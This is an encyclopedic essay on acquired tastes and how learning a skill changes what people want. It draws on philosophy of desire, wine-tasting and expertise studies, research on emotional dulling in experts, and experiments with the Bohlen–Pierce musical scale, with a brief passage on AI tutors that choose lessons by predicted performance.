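# Acquired tastes and how learning a skill changes what a person wants

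## What can change when a person learns a skill

An acquired taste is a liking that a person develops, through exposure, learning or effort, for something they at first disliked or ignored. People mostly use the phrase for food and drink, but it covers any aesthetic preference. The International Lexicon of Aesthetics' *Acquired Taste* (2018) gives jazz and classical music as examples, which children seldom enjoy spontaneously but adults can learn to appreciate. Writers were already arguing about acquired tastes in the eighteenth century. Edmund Burke accepted that people come to like tobacco and garlic, but held that they can still tell acquired likings from natural ones, which remain the true standard. Montesquieu thought that natural and acquired taste continually alter each other.

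Learning a skill can also change what a person wants. People who train as wine tasters, chess players or doctors set out to gain an ability, and often end up wanting different things as well. For example, a woman might book skiing lessons because her friends go to the Alps every January and she is tired of waiting for them in the café. She asks the instructor to teach her to turn and stop, and the first days frighten her. Three winters later, she gives up her summer week at the sea to pay for a second week of skiing, and she goes even when her friends stay at home.

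When a woman learns to ski and stops taking her holidays by the sea, the lessons are plainly part of the reason, even though nobody argued with her about the sea. This fits badly with a common view of teaching, in which a teacher provides an ability and the pupil uses it for whatever she already wanted, much as a driving school has no say in where its graduates drive. The lessons may only have let her find out what she had always been disposed to enjoy, in which case the common view needs little change. Or they may have given her a new want that she had not asked for, and we can't tell which from the holidays she books.

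### Preferences, likings, beliefs and goals

A preference is a disposition to choose one thing over another, whatever its cause. For example, the skier would choose the snow over the sea if both cost the same. A liking is the pleasure a person feels in an experience, such as the skier's delight in a fast run down an empty slope.

Preference and liking usually go together, but they can separate. According to *Predicting Behavior With Implicit Measures*, wanting a thing should generally vary with the pleasure it gives, but in addiction the wanting stays extremely strong long after the drug has stopped giving pleasure. The psychologist Kent Berridge uses "wanting", in quotation marks, to mean a brain process, tied to dopamine, that makes a reward motivating. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), he argues that this process is separable from pleasure. He also cites experiments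 in which people addicted to cocaine worked for infusions of the drug, and chose them over salt water, at doses too low for them to feel anything. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* calls the dissociation between wanting and liking "apparent". It presents Rolls's theory of motivation, in which a single specification of a goal explains both the effort to reach it and the emotion on reaching it. Researchers who accept this theory can still measure choices and pleasure separately, and it is wise to do so with learners because training might change one without the other, as wine training seems to do.

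A belief is supposed to match the world and is mistaken if it does not, like the skier's belief that the north slope is icy before noon. A desire moves a person to make the world a certain way, as her desire for a second week of snow moves her to book one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) compares beliefs to declarative sentences, which are true if the world conforms to them, and desires to imperatives, which are fulfilled by a change in the world. Philosophers call this contrast "direction of fit" and still dispute what it literally amounts to.

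According to the most widely held theory in that entry, to desire something is to be disposed to do what one believes is likely to bring it about. Action therefore depends on both beliefs and desires, and an observer who sees only the action cannot tell which has changed. If the skier moves to the north slope in the mornings, she may have come to enjoy ice or learned that the crowds arrive after lunch.

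An instrumental goal is something a person wants for what it leads to. At first, the skier wanted to turn and stop so that she could keep up with her friends. A terminal goal is something a person wants for its own sake, as skiing may be for her by the third winter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls terminal wants "intrinsic desires" and counts a desire as intrinsic if the person wants the thing at least partly for itself. The same want can therefore be both instrumental and terminal. The skier may now love skiing and still see it as a way to spend time with her friends.

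The origin of instrumental goals is fairly clear. A person who wants to keep up with her friends, and works out that lessons would help, comes to want lessons. The origin of terminal goals is more controversial. Psychological hedonists hold that people have only one, pleasure, and are born with it. Michael Smith has proposed that believing one would desire something if one were rational tends to produce a desire for it. Timothy Schroeder holds that reasoning plays no part. On his account, a small child whose mother's presence regularly comes before being fed and changed will come to want her presence for itself, whether or not the child has noticed how useful she is. If Schroeder is right, whatever repeatedly accompanies satisfaction can become an end, and lessons with plenty of praise and small successes provide that kind of repetition whether or not the teacher intends this effect.

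### Three routes from behaviour to motivation

Incentives often change what people do only while the incentives last. People paid to go to the gym, for instance, tend to stop going once the payments end. In *Change Behavior, Motivation Will Follow(?)*, Chapman and Gneezy (2024) ask when a change in behaviour also changes motivation, and distinguish three ways this can happen: discovering a preference, acquiring a taste and forming a habit.

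The simplest change is discovery. A person who has always refused raw fish tries sushi, finds the first bite delicious and orders it again. This is a discovered taste, a liking the person was already disposed to have and finds out about by trying the thing. Her belief about what she enjoys has changed, and the sign of this is that she enjoys the food on the first try. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2020), in *Preference discovery*, recreated this situation in an online experiment. They assigned participants payoffs for fictitious goods. Participants started with only guesses about these payoffs and learned about them by choosing. They eventually learned most of their assigned preferences but not all, and they reversed some choices, mainly in the early rounds. Because the experimenters had assigned the payoffs, the reversals can be explained without a change of taste. Participants also tried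 new goods less often over time, and a person who stops sampling early may never learn what she would have liked.

Acquiring a taste takes longer and begins with dislike or indifference. Someone who finds coffee bitter drinks it to fit in with friends, acting as if she liked it, and in time does like it. Chapman and Gneezy list three mechanisms that could bring this about:

- Mere exposure: people tend to develop more positive attitudes to things they meet repeatedly.
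- Habituation: the response to a repeated stimulus fades, so that the bitterness stops putting the drinker off.
- Conditioning: the caffeine follows the bitter taste so often that the taste itself becomes pleasant.

Habituation alone would only remove a dislike, so a full acquired taste needs something more. To recognise this route, a researcher could have the person rate the same coffee repeatedly over several months and look for a gradual rise in pleasure.

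Drinking more cups would not be enough to show that her taste has changed, because she may simply have learned that coffee wakes her up. Chapman and Gneezy call this "acquired instrumental behavior" and do not count it as a change of taste. Their test is to imagine a button that delivers the outcome without the activity. If she would press the button and skip the coffee, she was drinking it for the caffeine. If she likes coffee itself, she should be happy with a good decaffeinated cup and nobody watching. The test works well for coffee and seat belts, where one can describe the outcome apart from the activity. It is harder to apply to the skier. If she wants the feeling of a good descent, the button would have to deliver most of the skiing too.

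A habit can keep a person doing something even if she enjoys it no more than she did at the start. For example, someone joins a gym because of a free membership and continues after the offer ends. Psychologists call a behaviour a habit when a cue has come to trigger it. A student who cycles home every day after class may set off for home even on an evening when she has a dinner elsewhere. Economists mean that past visits make the next one easier, because the gym-goer now knows where to park and when the pool is crowded. A researcher can test for the first kind of habit by removing the reason for the behaviour and seeing whether the cue still triggers it, and for the second by moving the person to an unfamiliar gym and seeing whether she goes less.

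Chapman and Gneezy use "preference" as a synonym for "taste", so they say that a habit does not depend on a new preference. Yet their conclusion lists habit among the cases in which a preference is newly revealed or newly formed. The inconsistency disappears if a preference is a disposition to choose. Acquired taste, discovery and habit then all change preferences, but only an acquired taste has to change what a person likes. Discovery changes what she believes she likes, and a habit may change neither her likes nor her beliefs about them.

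Counting exposures is one practical way to separate the routes. Jones, Molitor and Reif (2024), in *How Do Habits Form?*, studied health screenings and found that completing a first one raised later screening rates by 32 to 36 percentage points, roughly doubling them. Completing a second had no detectable additional effect. A motive that grows by reinforcement should have grown again with the second screening, so the result counts against reinforcement. It does not single out discovery, since people may have learned that the appointment was quick, or how to arrange one. Observational estimates pointed to the opposite conclusion, so watching what a learner does may not reveal her route.

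Chapman and Gneezy class downhill skiing as discovery. Novices often find it frightening and frustrating, but Chapman and Gneezy argue that lessons give them the skill to discover a preference they already had. The International Lexicon of Aesthetics makes a similar distinction. Its "weak" sense of acquiring a taste covers both discovering a liking and learning enough to appreciate something, while its "strong" sense covers constructing or moulding one's own preferences, sometimes by forcing oneself.

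The skier may not have discovered a taste rather than acquired one. Like the coffee drinker, she began with dislike and came to feel pleasure after long practice. The claim that she was always disposed to enjoy skiing once she could do it may also be empty, because something similar is true of anyone who comes to enjoy anything. Comparing her with beginners who spend as many days on the snow but hardly improve could give the claim some content. If exposure produces the liking, those beginners should come to like skiing too, whereas if skill reveals it, they should go on disliking the sport until their turns get better. Chapman and Gneezy concede that the line between habit and acquired taste is not always clear, and the line between discovery and acquisition seems no clearer when a person has to master something before she can enjoy it.

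### Two boundaries for a teacher

A teacher who wants to give pupils abilities without changing what they want could try to follow one of two rules. The first is to change pupils' beliefs but not their desires. The second is to change how pupils pursue their ends but not the ends themselves.

The rules differ over instrumental desires. Suppose the instructor tells the skier that stronger legs would steady her turns, and she begins to want to exercise. The second rule clearly allows this new desire because it serves an old end. Whether the first rule allows it depends on whether the instructor changed the desire or only the belief behind it. Both rules can be tested on cases from wine, music, the professions and chess, including that of a child who first plays chess for sweets and later for the game itself.

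Either rule matters more when the teacher is an AI system that chooses what to show, say or set a person to improve that person's skill. A ski instructor picks the next exercise from experience and a glance at the pupil, whereas software can calculate which to pick. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tutor for the programming language Python that keeps a running estimate of each pupil's mastery. Before each problem, the tutor simulates many possible sequences of easier and harder problems, finds the one with the highest predicted performance and gives the pupil the first problem in that sequence. It then updates the estimate using the pupil's attempts and her conversation with a chatbot.

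In a trial with 770 high-school students in Taipei, this method raised final exam scores by 0.15 standard deviations compared with a fixed sequence of problems. The two groups completed almost the same number of problems. Chung and colleagues link nearly all of the gain to greater engagement, measured by time on the platform and number of attempts, but they do not treat the link as necessarily causal. Students may have worked longer because they had come to care about programming, or only because the problems suited them better. The researchers surveyed motivation at the start of the course, and their primary outcome was the exam.

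A system that selects lessons by their measured effect on scores will tend to choose lessons that make a pupil keener if those lessons also raise her scores, even if no one who built it thought about keenness. The AI tutors in *StudentBench* (2026), a comparison of AI and human tutoring for the GRE admissions test, had even more discretion, since they decided what to teach, planned the lessons and wrote the practice problems. The study defined learning gain as the post-test score minus the pre-test score, so a tutor could achieve the same gain whether or not the course changed what its pupils wanted.

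## Learning to taste wine: changed choices and weaker feelings

Wine is convenient for studying these changes because a researcher can compare the same pupil before and after a course. The researcher can also hide the label, so that knowing which bottles are famous is little help.

Spence and Wang (2019), in *Wine expertise*, reviewed the research and found that training changes what tasters know more than how sensitive they are to smells. In several of the studies, experts and ordinary drinkers detected a standard test odour at similar concentrations. Another study tested between 100 and 150 experts on ten odours that matter in wine, and the experts were more sensitive to only two. One was diacetyl, a buttery smell that professional courses teach students to notice. Differences in knowledge are easier to find. When a researcher asked people to sort wines into groups however they liked, experts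 sorted by grape variety and non-experts by qualities such as sweetness and fruitiness.

Training may still sharpen perception a little. In a 1966 study, 30 people judged whether two successive sips of white wine were the same, and they improved by 9% after only 20 practice trials. Spence and Wang also describe a more recent smell test at Oxford, which compared 19 people before and after five weeks of wine training with 13 untrained people. The trained group's average score rose by 0.63 and the untrained group's fell by 1.25. The difference was statistically significant, but two-thirds of it came from the untrained group getting worse, and Spence and Wang call the results preliminary. So a person who finishes a wine course probably smells much the same things in the glass as before and has new ways to sort and name them. Few of these experiments tested whether she also likes different wines.

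### Five weeks of blind tasting at Oxford

In *Does Blind Tasting Work?*, Wang and Prešern (2018) followed members of the Oxford University Blind Tasting Society, who taste wines without seeing the label and try to identify them. The tasters attended nine to 18 training sessions over five weeks in 2018. They guessed each wine's grape variety, origin and vintage, and Wang and Prešern also tracked which kinds of wine they preferred.

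Over the season the tasters' guesses about grape variety became more accurate, and they agreed with one another more often. The group's preferences also shifted towards older wines. The novices, who began with little experience, came to prefer more acidity and alcohol, and their preference for oak weakened. These changes took only five weeks and are what a wine merchant would expect in a customer who is becoming a connoisseur.

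The novices' preferences could have shifted without any change in what they liked. People usually choose the wine they enjoy most, but a student who has learned that acidic wines often keep well might buy a case of one to store for ten years, even though she still enjoys soft, oaky wines more. She would have a new belief and a new instrumental goal, but she would like the same wines as before.

If the novices' liking did change, they may have discovered a taste or acquired one. Few students have drunk much old wine, so some may have tried it for the first time that season and found that they enjoyed it. A quick rise in scores after the first few old bottles would fit discovery, while a slow rise over the five weeks would better fit an acquired taste. Better perception could also have played a part, since Spence and Wang report that the tasters became more accurate at judging acidity. A novice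 who had always enjoyed acidity but had trouble detecting it might score acidic wines more consistently once she could recognise them. This explanation works less well for oak, because clearer perception alone should have strengthened the novices' early preference for oaked wine, and that preference weakened.

The study had no control group, so it is hard to attribute any of these changes to the training. During the five weeks of instruction, the novices also drank a great deal of unfamiliar wine with people who already had opinions about it. The shift could have come from the instruction, the exposure, the company or some mixture of them. A second group that drank the same wines at the same pace, without teaching or discussion, would show how much exposure alone can do.

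The tasters had also chosen to join a blind tasting society. People who do that probably hope to become the kind of person who appreciates old Burgundy, and may be readier than most to start liking it. Everyone in the study had attended at least nine sessions, so the results leave out anyone who disliked the wines and quit early.

In *Does Blind Tasting Work? Another Look*, Capehart (2019) reanalysed the Oxford data and concluded that training had only small effects on accuracy. He added that even these estimates may be too high, because people with a talent for tasting may be more likely to train. He thought training may work only as a way of selecting good tasters. His criticism doesn't directly address the change in preferences, but if the novices had hardly improved at telling wines apart, better perception can't explain much of that change, and exposure or company becomes the more plausible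 cause.

### Comparing experts with everyone else

If wine training reliably changes what people like, people who know a lot about wine should like different wines from people who know little. Frøst and Noble (2002), in *Preliminary study of the effect of knowledge and sensory expertise on liking*, looked for this difference in 57 people at the University of California, Davis, 18 of whom worked in wine or were studying winemaking. They gave each person an 11-question quiz about wine and a sensory test with five tasks, such as saying which of two wines smelled more strongly of berries. Quiz scores did not correlate with scores on the sensory test.

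The participants then rated 12 red wines from 1, "dislike extremely", to 9, "like extremely". Knowledge made little difference to how much they liked the wines. People with middling sensory skill gave lower ratings than both the least and the most skilled. Differences between individuals were much larger than any effect of expertise.

This seems to contradict the Oxford result, but both could be right. Frøst and Noble compared different people at a single time, and people's tastes in wine vary so much that the variation could easily hide a moderate effect of learning. Wang and Prešern compared each taster with herself a few weeks earlier. Someone's taste can also change without changing how much she likes wine on average. A woman who used to give oaky wines an 8 and sharp ones a 4, and now does the reverse, has the same average as before. Frøst and Noble did find that their groups had different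 patterns of liking, though the overall levels were similar.

As a group, the Davis participants tended to like wines with notes of vanilla and oak and to dislike sour or leathery ones. The Oxford novices moved away from roughly the same taste. The match is only suggestive, because the wines' sensory qualities explained just 25% of the variation in how much the Davis participants liked them.

*Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?* (Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues, 2008) used far more data, with 6,175 ratings from 17 blind tastings in the United States. In these tastings, 506 volunteers tried 523 wines costing between $1.65 and $150 a bottle. Neither the person pouring nor the person drinking knew what the wine was. Volunteers rated each wine they tried "Bad", "Okay", "Good" or "Great" before talking to anyone about it, and the researchers coded these ratings from 1 to 4.

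On average, people enjoyed the expensive wines slightly less. About 12% of the volunteers had some wine training, such as a sommelier course, and for them the relationship was different. Goldstein and colleagues fitted a straight line for each group, using the natural logarithm of the price so that a doubling in price counts the same at $5 as at $50:

- Untrained tasters: rating = 2.337 − 0.048 × ln(price)
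- Trained tasters: rating = 1.889 + 0.090 × ln(price)

If one wine costs ten times as much as another, the equations predict that an untrained taster will rate the expensive one about four points lower on a 100-point scale, and a trained taster about seven points higher. This difference between the groups is statistically significant. It is less certain that trained tasters enjoy expensive wine more, because the rise in their ratings with price is significant only at the 10% level. Goldstein and colleagues therefore claim only that the relationship is "non-negative" for experts.

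The trained tasters' line also starts lower, so the equations predict that they will enjoy cheap wine less than other people do. The lines cross at $25.70, but that figure shouldn't be taken literally, because the same calculation gives about $12 when the cheapest and most expensive tenths of the wines are left out. Since $8 is below both figures, a beginner who mostly drinks wine at that price might reasonably hesitate to take a course.

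Price and training together explain only about 0.5% of the variation in the ratings. How much a person enjoys a particular glass depends mostly on other things, which agrees with what Frøst and Noble found at Davis.

Goldstein and colleagues ask whether their experts had acquired a taste or had an inborn ability that drew them to wine training. Their data can't show which, because they compared people who had trained with people who had not. The Oxford study provides slightly better evidence because it followed the same tasters through their training, and its novices did change. But it had no control group and everyone in it had volunteered, so some of them might have come to like old and acidic wines even without the society.

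### Whether trained tasters deceive themselves

The philosopher Kevin Melchionne argues that acquiring a taste can involve self-deception. Someone who wants to like a thing acts as if she already does, and in time she may come to believe it, whether or not she enjoys the thing. The International Lexicon of Aesthetics gives the example of a person who believes she appreciates contemporary art but is really acting on a wish to look sophisticated. A wine taster in the same position would choose the sharp old wine and sincerely say that she loved it. Her preference and her belief about what she likes would have changed, but she would not enjoy the wine.

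A related complaint is that people who work on their own tastes betray who they are. Arielli (2016), in *Notes on the Self-Manipulation of Taste*, attributes this worry to Melchionne and doubts it has much force. He points out that the tastes people think of as truly their own also came from upbringing, biology, the media and other influences they did not choose and mostly cannot see. He adds that people try to change their tastes all the time. They take up tennis because the boss plays, try to enjoy exercise, or hope to stop falling for difficult partners.

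Arielli explains such efforts with the idea of a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have. He quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that a person may prefer bridge to poetry and yet think it better to prefer poetry. Similarly, a student might prefer sweet rosé but wish she preferred dry Riesling. This wish could lead her to taste Riesling patiently and attentively until she enjoyed it, or to claim and believe that she enjoyed it before she actually did.

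Arielli's defence of people who change their tastes on purpose does not show that they succeed. The Lexicon sensibly suggests that if a person does come to enjoy something, one can argue that her experience is genuine, even if she began for snobbish reasons and the taste does not last. Her motive then matters less than whether she feels the pleasure, which experiments can partly test.

Blind tasting removes one important source of error. Goldstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which people drank the same wine under different price tags and found it more pleasant when they thought it cost more. Brain scans were consistent with the drinkers' reports, so the price may have changed the pleasure itself as well as what people said about it. A taster at Oxford didn't know the wine's price or whether it had a famous name, so if she gave an old wine a high score, she was responding to the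 wine itself.

She may also have been responding to what she could infer about the wine. The society teaches its members to work out a wine's grape, origin and age from its taste, and the better they become at this, the less blind the tasting is. A novice who drinks an old Bordeaux from an unmarked glass doesn't know that it is a prized wine. By the end of the course she may recognise the smell of age, remember that connoisseurs value it, and raise her score without enjoying the wine any more than before. The trained tasters whom Goldstein and colleagues studied might likewise have recognised expensive styles and raised their scores accordingly. Blind tasting is therefore much better at detecting snobbery based on labels than snobbery based on learned knowledge of wine.

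Things other than the wine can still influence trained tasters. Spence and Wang report an experiment at a winemaking conference, where 154 wine professionals tasted white wines while listening to music that people associate with sweet or sour tastes. The music changed how sweet and sour the wines seemed, regardless of the tasters' years of experience.

Researchers could better test for self-deception by observing trained tasters when they have nobody to impress, including themselves. They could give the tasters a mixed case to drink at home, ask for no notes, and record which bottles they finish. They could also serve cheap wines that imitate a prestigious style alongside prestigious wines that do not taste typical. This second test would not settle the matter alone, because a taster who rates the imitation highly may just enjoy the style. But a large gap between her ratings and what she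 finishes at home would be hard to explain if she really enjoyed the wines she rated highly.

### Emotion in the reviews of experts

A taster's feelings can also change while her choices stay the same. In *Emotionally Numb*, Rocklage, Rucker and colleagues (2021) studied how strongly people respond to things they consume for pleasure, using more than six million observations from over 700,000 consumers. They concluded that people feel less intense emotion as they become experts in wine, beer, films or photographs.

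Much of the evidence depends on the Evaluative Lexicon, a program Rocklage developed. It scores evaluative words from 0 to 9 by how emotional they are, and gives a text the average score of those words. Kellogg Insight's *Expertise Can Be a Buzzkill* (2021), an account of the research from two of the researchers' own university, lists "loved" at 8.26 and "enjoyable" at 6.58, so a review with only those two evaluative words scores 7.42. A word can be very positive without being very emotional, as with "perfect", which is high praise but less emotional than "loved".

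The first, cross-sectional part of the research compared different people. Rocklage and colleagues analyzed 13 years of film reviews from the website Rotten Tomatoes and found that professional critics scored 0.126 points lower than members of the public. This difference is small, about what one would see if every review were a single word and one reviewer in thirteen wrote "enjoyable" instead of "loved".

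Professional critics also gave films lower ratings than amateur critics did, and students gave the highest ratings, in a comparison described in *Do professional movie critics evaluate films the same way as the rest of us?* (Jarrett, 2009). Harsher ratings can't explain the finding about emotion, because Rocklage and colleagues controlled for how positive each review was, along with its length and the film's release year. The finding could still have other explanations. Less emotional people may be more likely to become critics, and newspaper editors may cut words like "loved" from reviews.

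The longitudinal part, which followed the same people over time, deals with both of these. Rocklage and colleagues tracked users of CellarTracker and BeerAdvocate, two websites where people log notes on the wines and beers they drink. The more a person had tasted, the less emotional her notes became, whether she liked the drink or not. A naturally cool temperament wouldn't explain this change, because it would have shown from her first note.

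But experience involves more than gaining expertise. Someone who has logged 500 wines has learned a lot about wine, but habituation from drinking them could by itself have dulled her response. She has also spent years reading other people's notes and may have picked up their style. On a website where the regulars write "firm tannins, medium finish", a newcomer may soon feel silly writing "I adored this".

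The experiments help separate learning from repetition. In the first, 601 people online looked at six photographs and described each with two to four adjectives from a list of 42. Half then took a short course on photography, which introduced ideas such as composition, colour and theme, while the other half took one on wine. Afterwards everyone described six new photographs and said to what extent they had judged them "as an expert might".

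People who took the photography course and said they had applied it chose adjectives about 0.1 points less emotional than before. The wine group hardly changed, and neither did people who took the photography course but did not apply it. Everyone had seen the same number of photographs, so repetition cannot explain why only some of them chose less emotional adjectives.

Rocklage and colleagues attribute the drop to what they call cognitive structure, a set of categories and criteria for analysing a thing. A person who sees a photograph of a storm at sea may simply find it frightening before the course, but afterwards she checks where the horizon falls and how the photographer has used colour. These checks help her judge the picture consistently, but they take some of her attention away from the storm. On this account, knowledge dulls a person's response only while she is using it, which would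 explain why people who ignored the course felt no different.

A weakness of this experiment is that the researchers randomly assigned who took the photography course, but not who applied it. Participants reported for themselves whether they had done so. Those who said they judged the pictures like an expert may be people who try hard to do what seems expected of them, and they may have picked less emotional adjectives for the same reason. A stronger test would teach everyone the course and then tell a randomly chosen half to apply it.

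In the second experiment, 196 people described ten photographs and rated their own expertise in photography. Among the half given very little guidance, people who considered themselves more expert chose less emotional adjectives, as in the earlier studies. When the researchers asked the other half to concentrate on any feelings the pictures gave them, experts and novices chose equally emotional words. Rucker told Thier (2021), in *Lacking passion for your job right now?*, that experts can still feel emotion but do not turn to it by default. If he is right, the skill has changed experts' habits of attention without reducing their capacity to be moved.

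But an instruction to attend to feelings is also a strong hint about which adjectives to pick, so an expert who felt nothing could still have chosen "wonderful". The same doubt applies to all the studies that measure emotion by words. *Expression Modalities* (Berger, Rocklage and Packard, 2016) reports six studies and finds that people express less emotional attitudes in writing than in speech, because writing gives them more time to deliberate. Experts may deliberate longer than novices when they write a review, in which case some of the coolness could come from the writing rather than the tasting. Rocklage and colleagues say that their result holds across several measures of emotion, which makes it less likely that word choice explains all of it.

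Brain scans offer some independent support. Spence and Wang describe a study in which seven sommeliers and seven untrained men tasted wine in a scanner. The sommeliers had more activity in an area involved in working memory, and the untrained men had more in the amygdala, which is involved in processing emotion, as one would expect if experts analyse wine and novices react to it emotionally. However, the study was small, and participants lay on their backs while a tube pumped two millilitres of wine at a time into their mouths. These conditions probably weakened the emotional responses of both groups.

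The studies provide fairly good evidence that people respond with less emotion to a drink when they analyse it, and weaker evidence that years of expertise make this change permanent. The measured effects are small. They also don't show how much pleasure experts lose, since a calm pleasure can still be a great one. The website users' reactions to bad wines weakened along with their reactions to good ones, and being less bothered by a bad wine is a benefit.

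### Why people keep going

Many people work hard to become experts in the things they love, even though expertise may dull their emotional response, at least slightly. One explanation is that they do not expect this. Nordgren, who carried out the research with Rocklage and Rucker, told Kellogg Insight that people presume expertise will unlock their emotional response. People are also poor at imagining that their tastes will change. Arielli cites a survey of 20,000 people by the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach and Daniel Gilbert, in which most admitted that their tastes had changed in the past but expected their present tastes to last.

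People may enrol in a wine course without knowing that the thrill will fade, but a taster who is still logging wines ten years later has had plenty of time to notice. She may go on because other rewards have grown. Identifying an unmarked glass as a Chenin Blanc from the Loire is satisfying in the way that solving a crossword is, and a beginner cannot do it. Confidence may be another reward. Northeastern University describes a study in which Rocklage and colleagues followed about 30,000 wine drinkers, 50,000 beer drinkers and 12,000 cosmetics users through their online reviews. The reviewers' confidence, measured from their language, fell as they gained experience and later rose again, and they were more likely to abandon a brand around the low point. A wine drinker whose confidence has recovered may enjoy being sure of her opinions.

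Economists would say that she has built up consumption capital, which is past experience that makes each further hour of an activity more rewarding. This fits her persistence well if the reward can be something other than strong emotion.

She may keep going for the sake of status. The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, as summarised in the International Lexicon of Aesthetics, argued that people cultivate tastes partly to set themselves apart from other classes. A taster who feels very little can still gain status if other people admire her knowledge. She may also want wine more than she enjoys it, as people with addictions want drugs that no longer please them. This is plausible because wine contains alcohol, but the critics on Rotten Tomatoes were also less emotional than the public, and films contain no drug to keep them coming back.

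The button test that Chapman and Gneezy used for coffee helps to distinguish some of these motives. In a wine version, pressing a button gives the taster exactly the pleasure of a fine wine, with no glass in front of her and nothing to identify. A beginner who drinks wine for the pleasure should be glad to press it. For a taster who has come to care about telling one wine from another, the button would leave out the part she wants. Her goal has changed along with her feelings. She began learning about wine to enjoy it more, and now she wants to understand it for its own sake, including wines she does not much enjoy.

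When they joined, nobody seems to have asked the Oxford novices whether they wanted this, and some people would not. Nordgren says he now skips books and articles about things he likes, because he wants to keep experiencing them the same way. A wine teacher could tell pupils at the first class that their feelings about wine may weaken, so that they could make the same choice. She could also end each class with a glass that nobody has to describe, since the photography experiment gives some reason to think that experts can recover their feelings by turning their attention back to them.

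## Learning to care about music

The Oxford wine tasters took lessons and drank unfamiliar wine during the same five weeks, so nobody could say which of the two had changed their preferences. Researchers who study music have more control because they can compose tunes in a style nobody has heard before and decide exactly how often each person hears them.

Several psychologists have done this with the Bohlen–Pierce scale, which no mainstream musical culture has adopted. Most of the world's music uses the octave, in which the higher note has twice the frequency of the lower one. The Bohlen–Pierce scale uses a tripling instead and divides it into 13 steps. Each step raises the frequency by about 8.8%, compared with 5.9% between neighbouring keys on a piano, so few of the notes fall where a listener expects them.

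### Learning unfamiliar melodies and liking them

For *Learning and liking an artificial musical system*, Loui and Wessel (2008) composed melodies in this scale using fixed rules about which chords could follow which. They played the melodies to people, then tested whether the listeners recognised what they had heard, whether they could pick out new melodies that obeyed the same rules, and which melodies they preferred.

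In the first experiment, people heard 15 melodies 27 times each. They learned the melodies' rules well enough to apply them to new melodies, but they were about equally fond of familiar melodies, new ones and ones that broke the rules. In the second, people heard only 10 melodies, 40 times each. They recognised these very well and preferred them to the others, but they couldn't pick out new melodies that followed the rules. Both groups heard about 400 performances, so the amount of listening can't explain the difference. It seems that people learned the rules from hearing a variety of melodies and came to like melodies by hearing them repeatedly. The evidence is limited, however, because an effect can show up in one experiment and not in another even if it is of similar size in both.

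In a later study, *Humans Rapidly Learn Grammatical Structure in a New Musical Scale* (Loui, Wessel and Hudson Kam, 2010), people learned the scale's rules after 25 to 30 minutes of passive listening and also came to prefer melodies they had heard repeatedly. But they preferred particular tunes, and someone can grow fond of a song from hearing it in a shop every day without wanting to hear anything else in that style.

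*Generating New Musical Preferences From Multilevel Mapping of Predictions to Reward* (Kathios, Sachs and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest set of experiments of this kind, nine studies with 1,185 adults in the United States and China. In the first study, 169 people listened to Bohlen–Pierce melodies for 22 minutes. Some melodies played twice and others up to 16 times. To keep them attentive, the researchers asked the listeners to press a key whenever they heard a wobbling note. Afterwards the listeners rated each melody from 1 to 6 for how familiar it was and how much they liked it.

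Exposure raised familiarity much more than liking. Across the first four studies, with 667 listeners in total, one standard deviation more exposure raised familiarity by 0.33 standard deviations and liking by 0.04. The rise in liking was reliable, since all four studies detected it.

The listeners also rated versions of the melodies whose endings broke the rules of the scale. They liked these less than the originals, and in the combined data the gap widened slightly for melodies they had heard more often. Kathios and colleagues argue that people enjoy predicting music successfully. If they are right, some of the pleasure depends on skill, because a listener has to learn how a melody should end before a wrong ending can disappoint her. The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker similarly describe a music listener as someone whose tastes stay fixed while she gets better at enjoying music.

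Two people can learn the same tunes equally well, but only one of them may come to enjoy them more. Kathios and colleagues used a questionnaire to measure how much pleasure people usually get from music, and split the sample into thirds by score. Familiarity grew in much the same way in all three groups. More exposure led to more liking in two of them, but among the people who got the least pleasure from music, liking rose at first and then fell as the repetitions continued.

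Conversely, a listener's liking can reflect a rule that she can't apply deliberately. Kuhn and Dienes, in *Implicit Learning of Nonlocal Musical Rules*, played people tunes built on inversion, which turns a melody upside down so that a step up becomes a step down. Some listeners then judged whether new tunes followed the rule, and others rated how much they liked them. Only the liking ratings were sensitive to inversion. These listeners seem to have had a taste for inverted tunes before they could identify them.

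When learning and liking go together, the liking may have come first. In six experiments reported in *Listeners Remember Music They Like*, Stalinski and Schellenberg asked people to rate unfamiliar excerpts and later tested whether they recognised them. People recognised an excerpt better if they had liked it. A student who does well in a music course may have learned more because she enjoyed the pieces from the start.

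All of these experiments measured liking through ratings, which required no sacrifice from the listener. None of them shows that anyone later sought out more Bohlen–Pierce music, so they are better evidence about pleasure than about preference or caring for music.

### What years of musical training change

Years of training might do more than half an hour of listening. McDermott, Lehr and Oxenham (2010) studied the preference for consonance, the quality of chords that sound smooth and settled to most Western listeners. The review *Simultaneous Consonance in Music Perception and Composition* reports that they played people 14 chords and measured the gap between each person's ratings of the chords that were most popular overall and those that were least popular. They also measured how much each person liked harmonicity. A sound has high harmonicity when its frequencies are whole-number multiples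 of one low frequency, as in a single sung note.

People who liked harmonicity more also had a stronger preference for consonant chords. *The pleasantness of sensory dissonance is mediated by musical style and expertise* adds that the liking for harmonicity was stronger in people with more musical expertise. But McDermott and colleagues compared different people and did not follow anyone through training, so the liking may have come first. A child who already loves the sound of a clean chord may be more likely to persist with the violin. The review also calls the findings preliminary, because the researchers had done little to validate their measures.

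According to *Is Harmonicity a Misnomer for Cultural Familiarity in Consonance Preferences?*, musicians differ from other people when they report how consonant or pleasant a chord is, but studies of brain responses and reaction times have not found this difference. Musicians may have learned which chords they are supposed to find pleasant, much as a trained wine taster may raise her score when she recognises the smell of age. The preference for consonance may also be partly cultural. *Development of tonality and consonance categorization ability and preferences*, a study of young children, notes that the Tsimané people of Bolivia do not prefer consonant chords to dissonant ones.

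Other comparisons of musicians with non-musicians have had mixed results. *Musicians and non-musicians show different preference profiles for single chords* describes one study that found no effect of training on chord ratings, and another in which people with more training enjoyed simple chords less. The second result resembles the lower ratings that trained wine tasters gave to cheap bottles.

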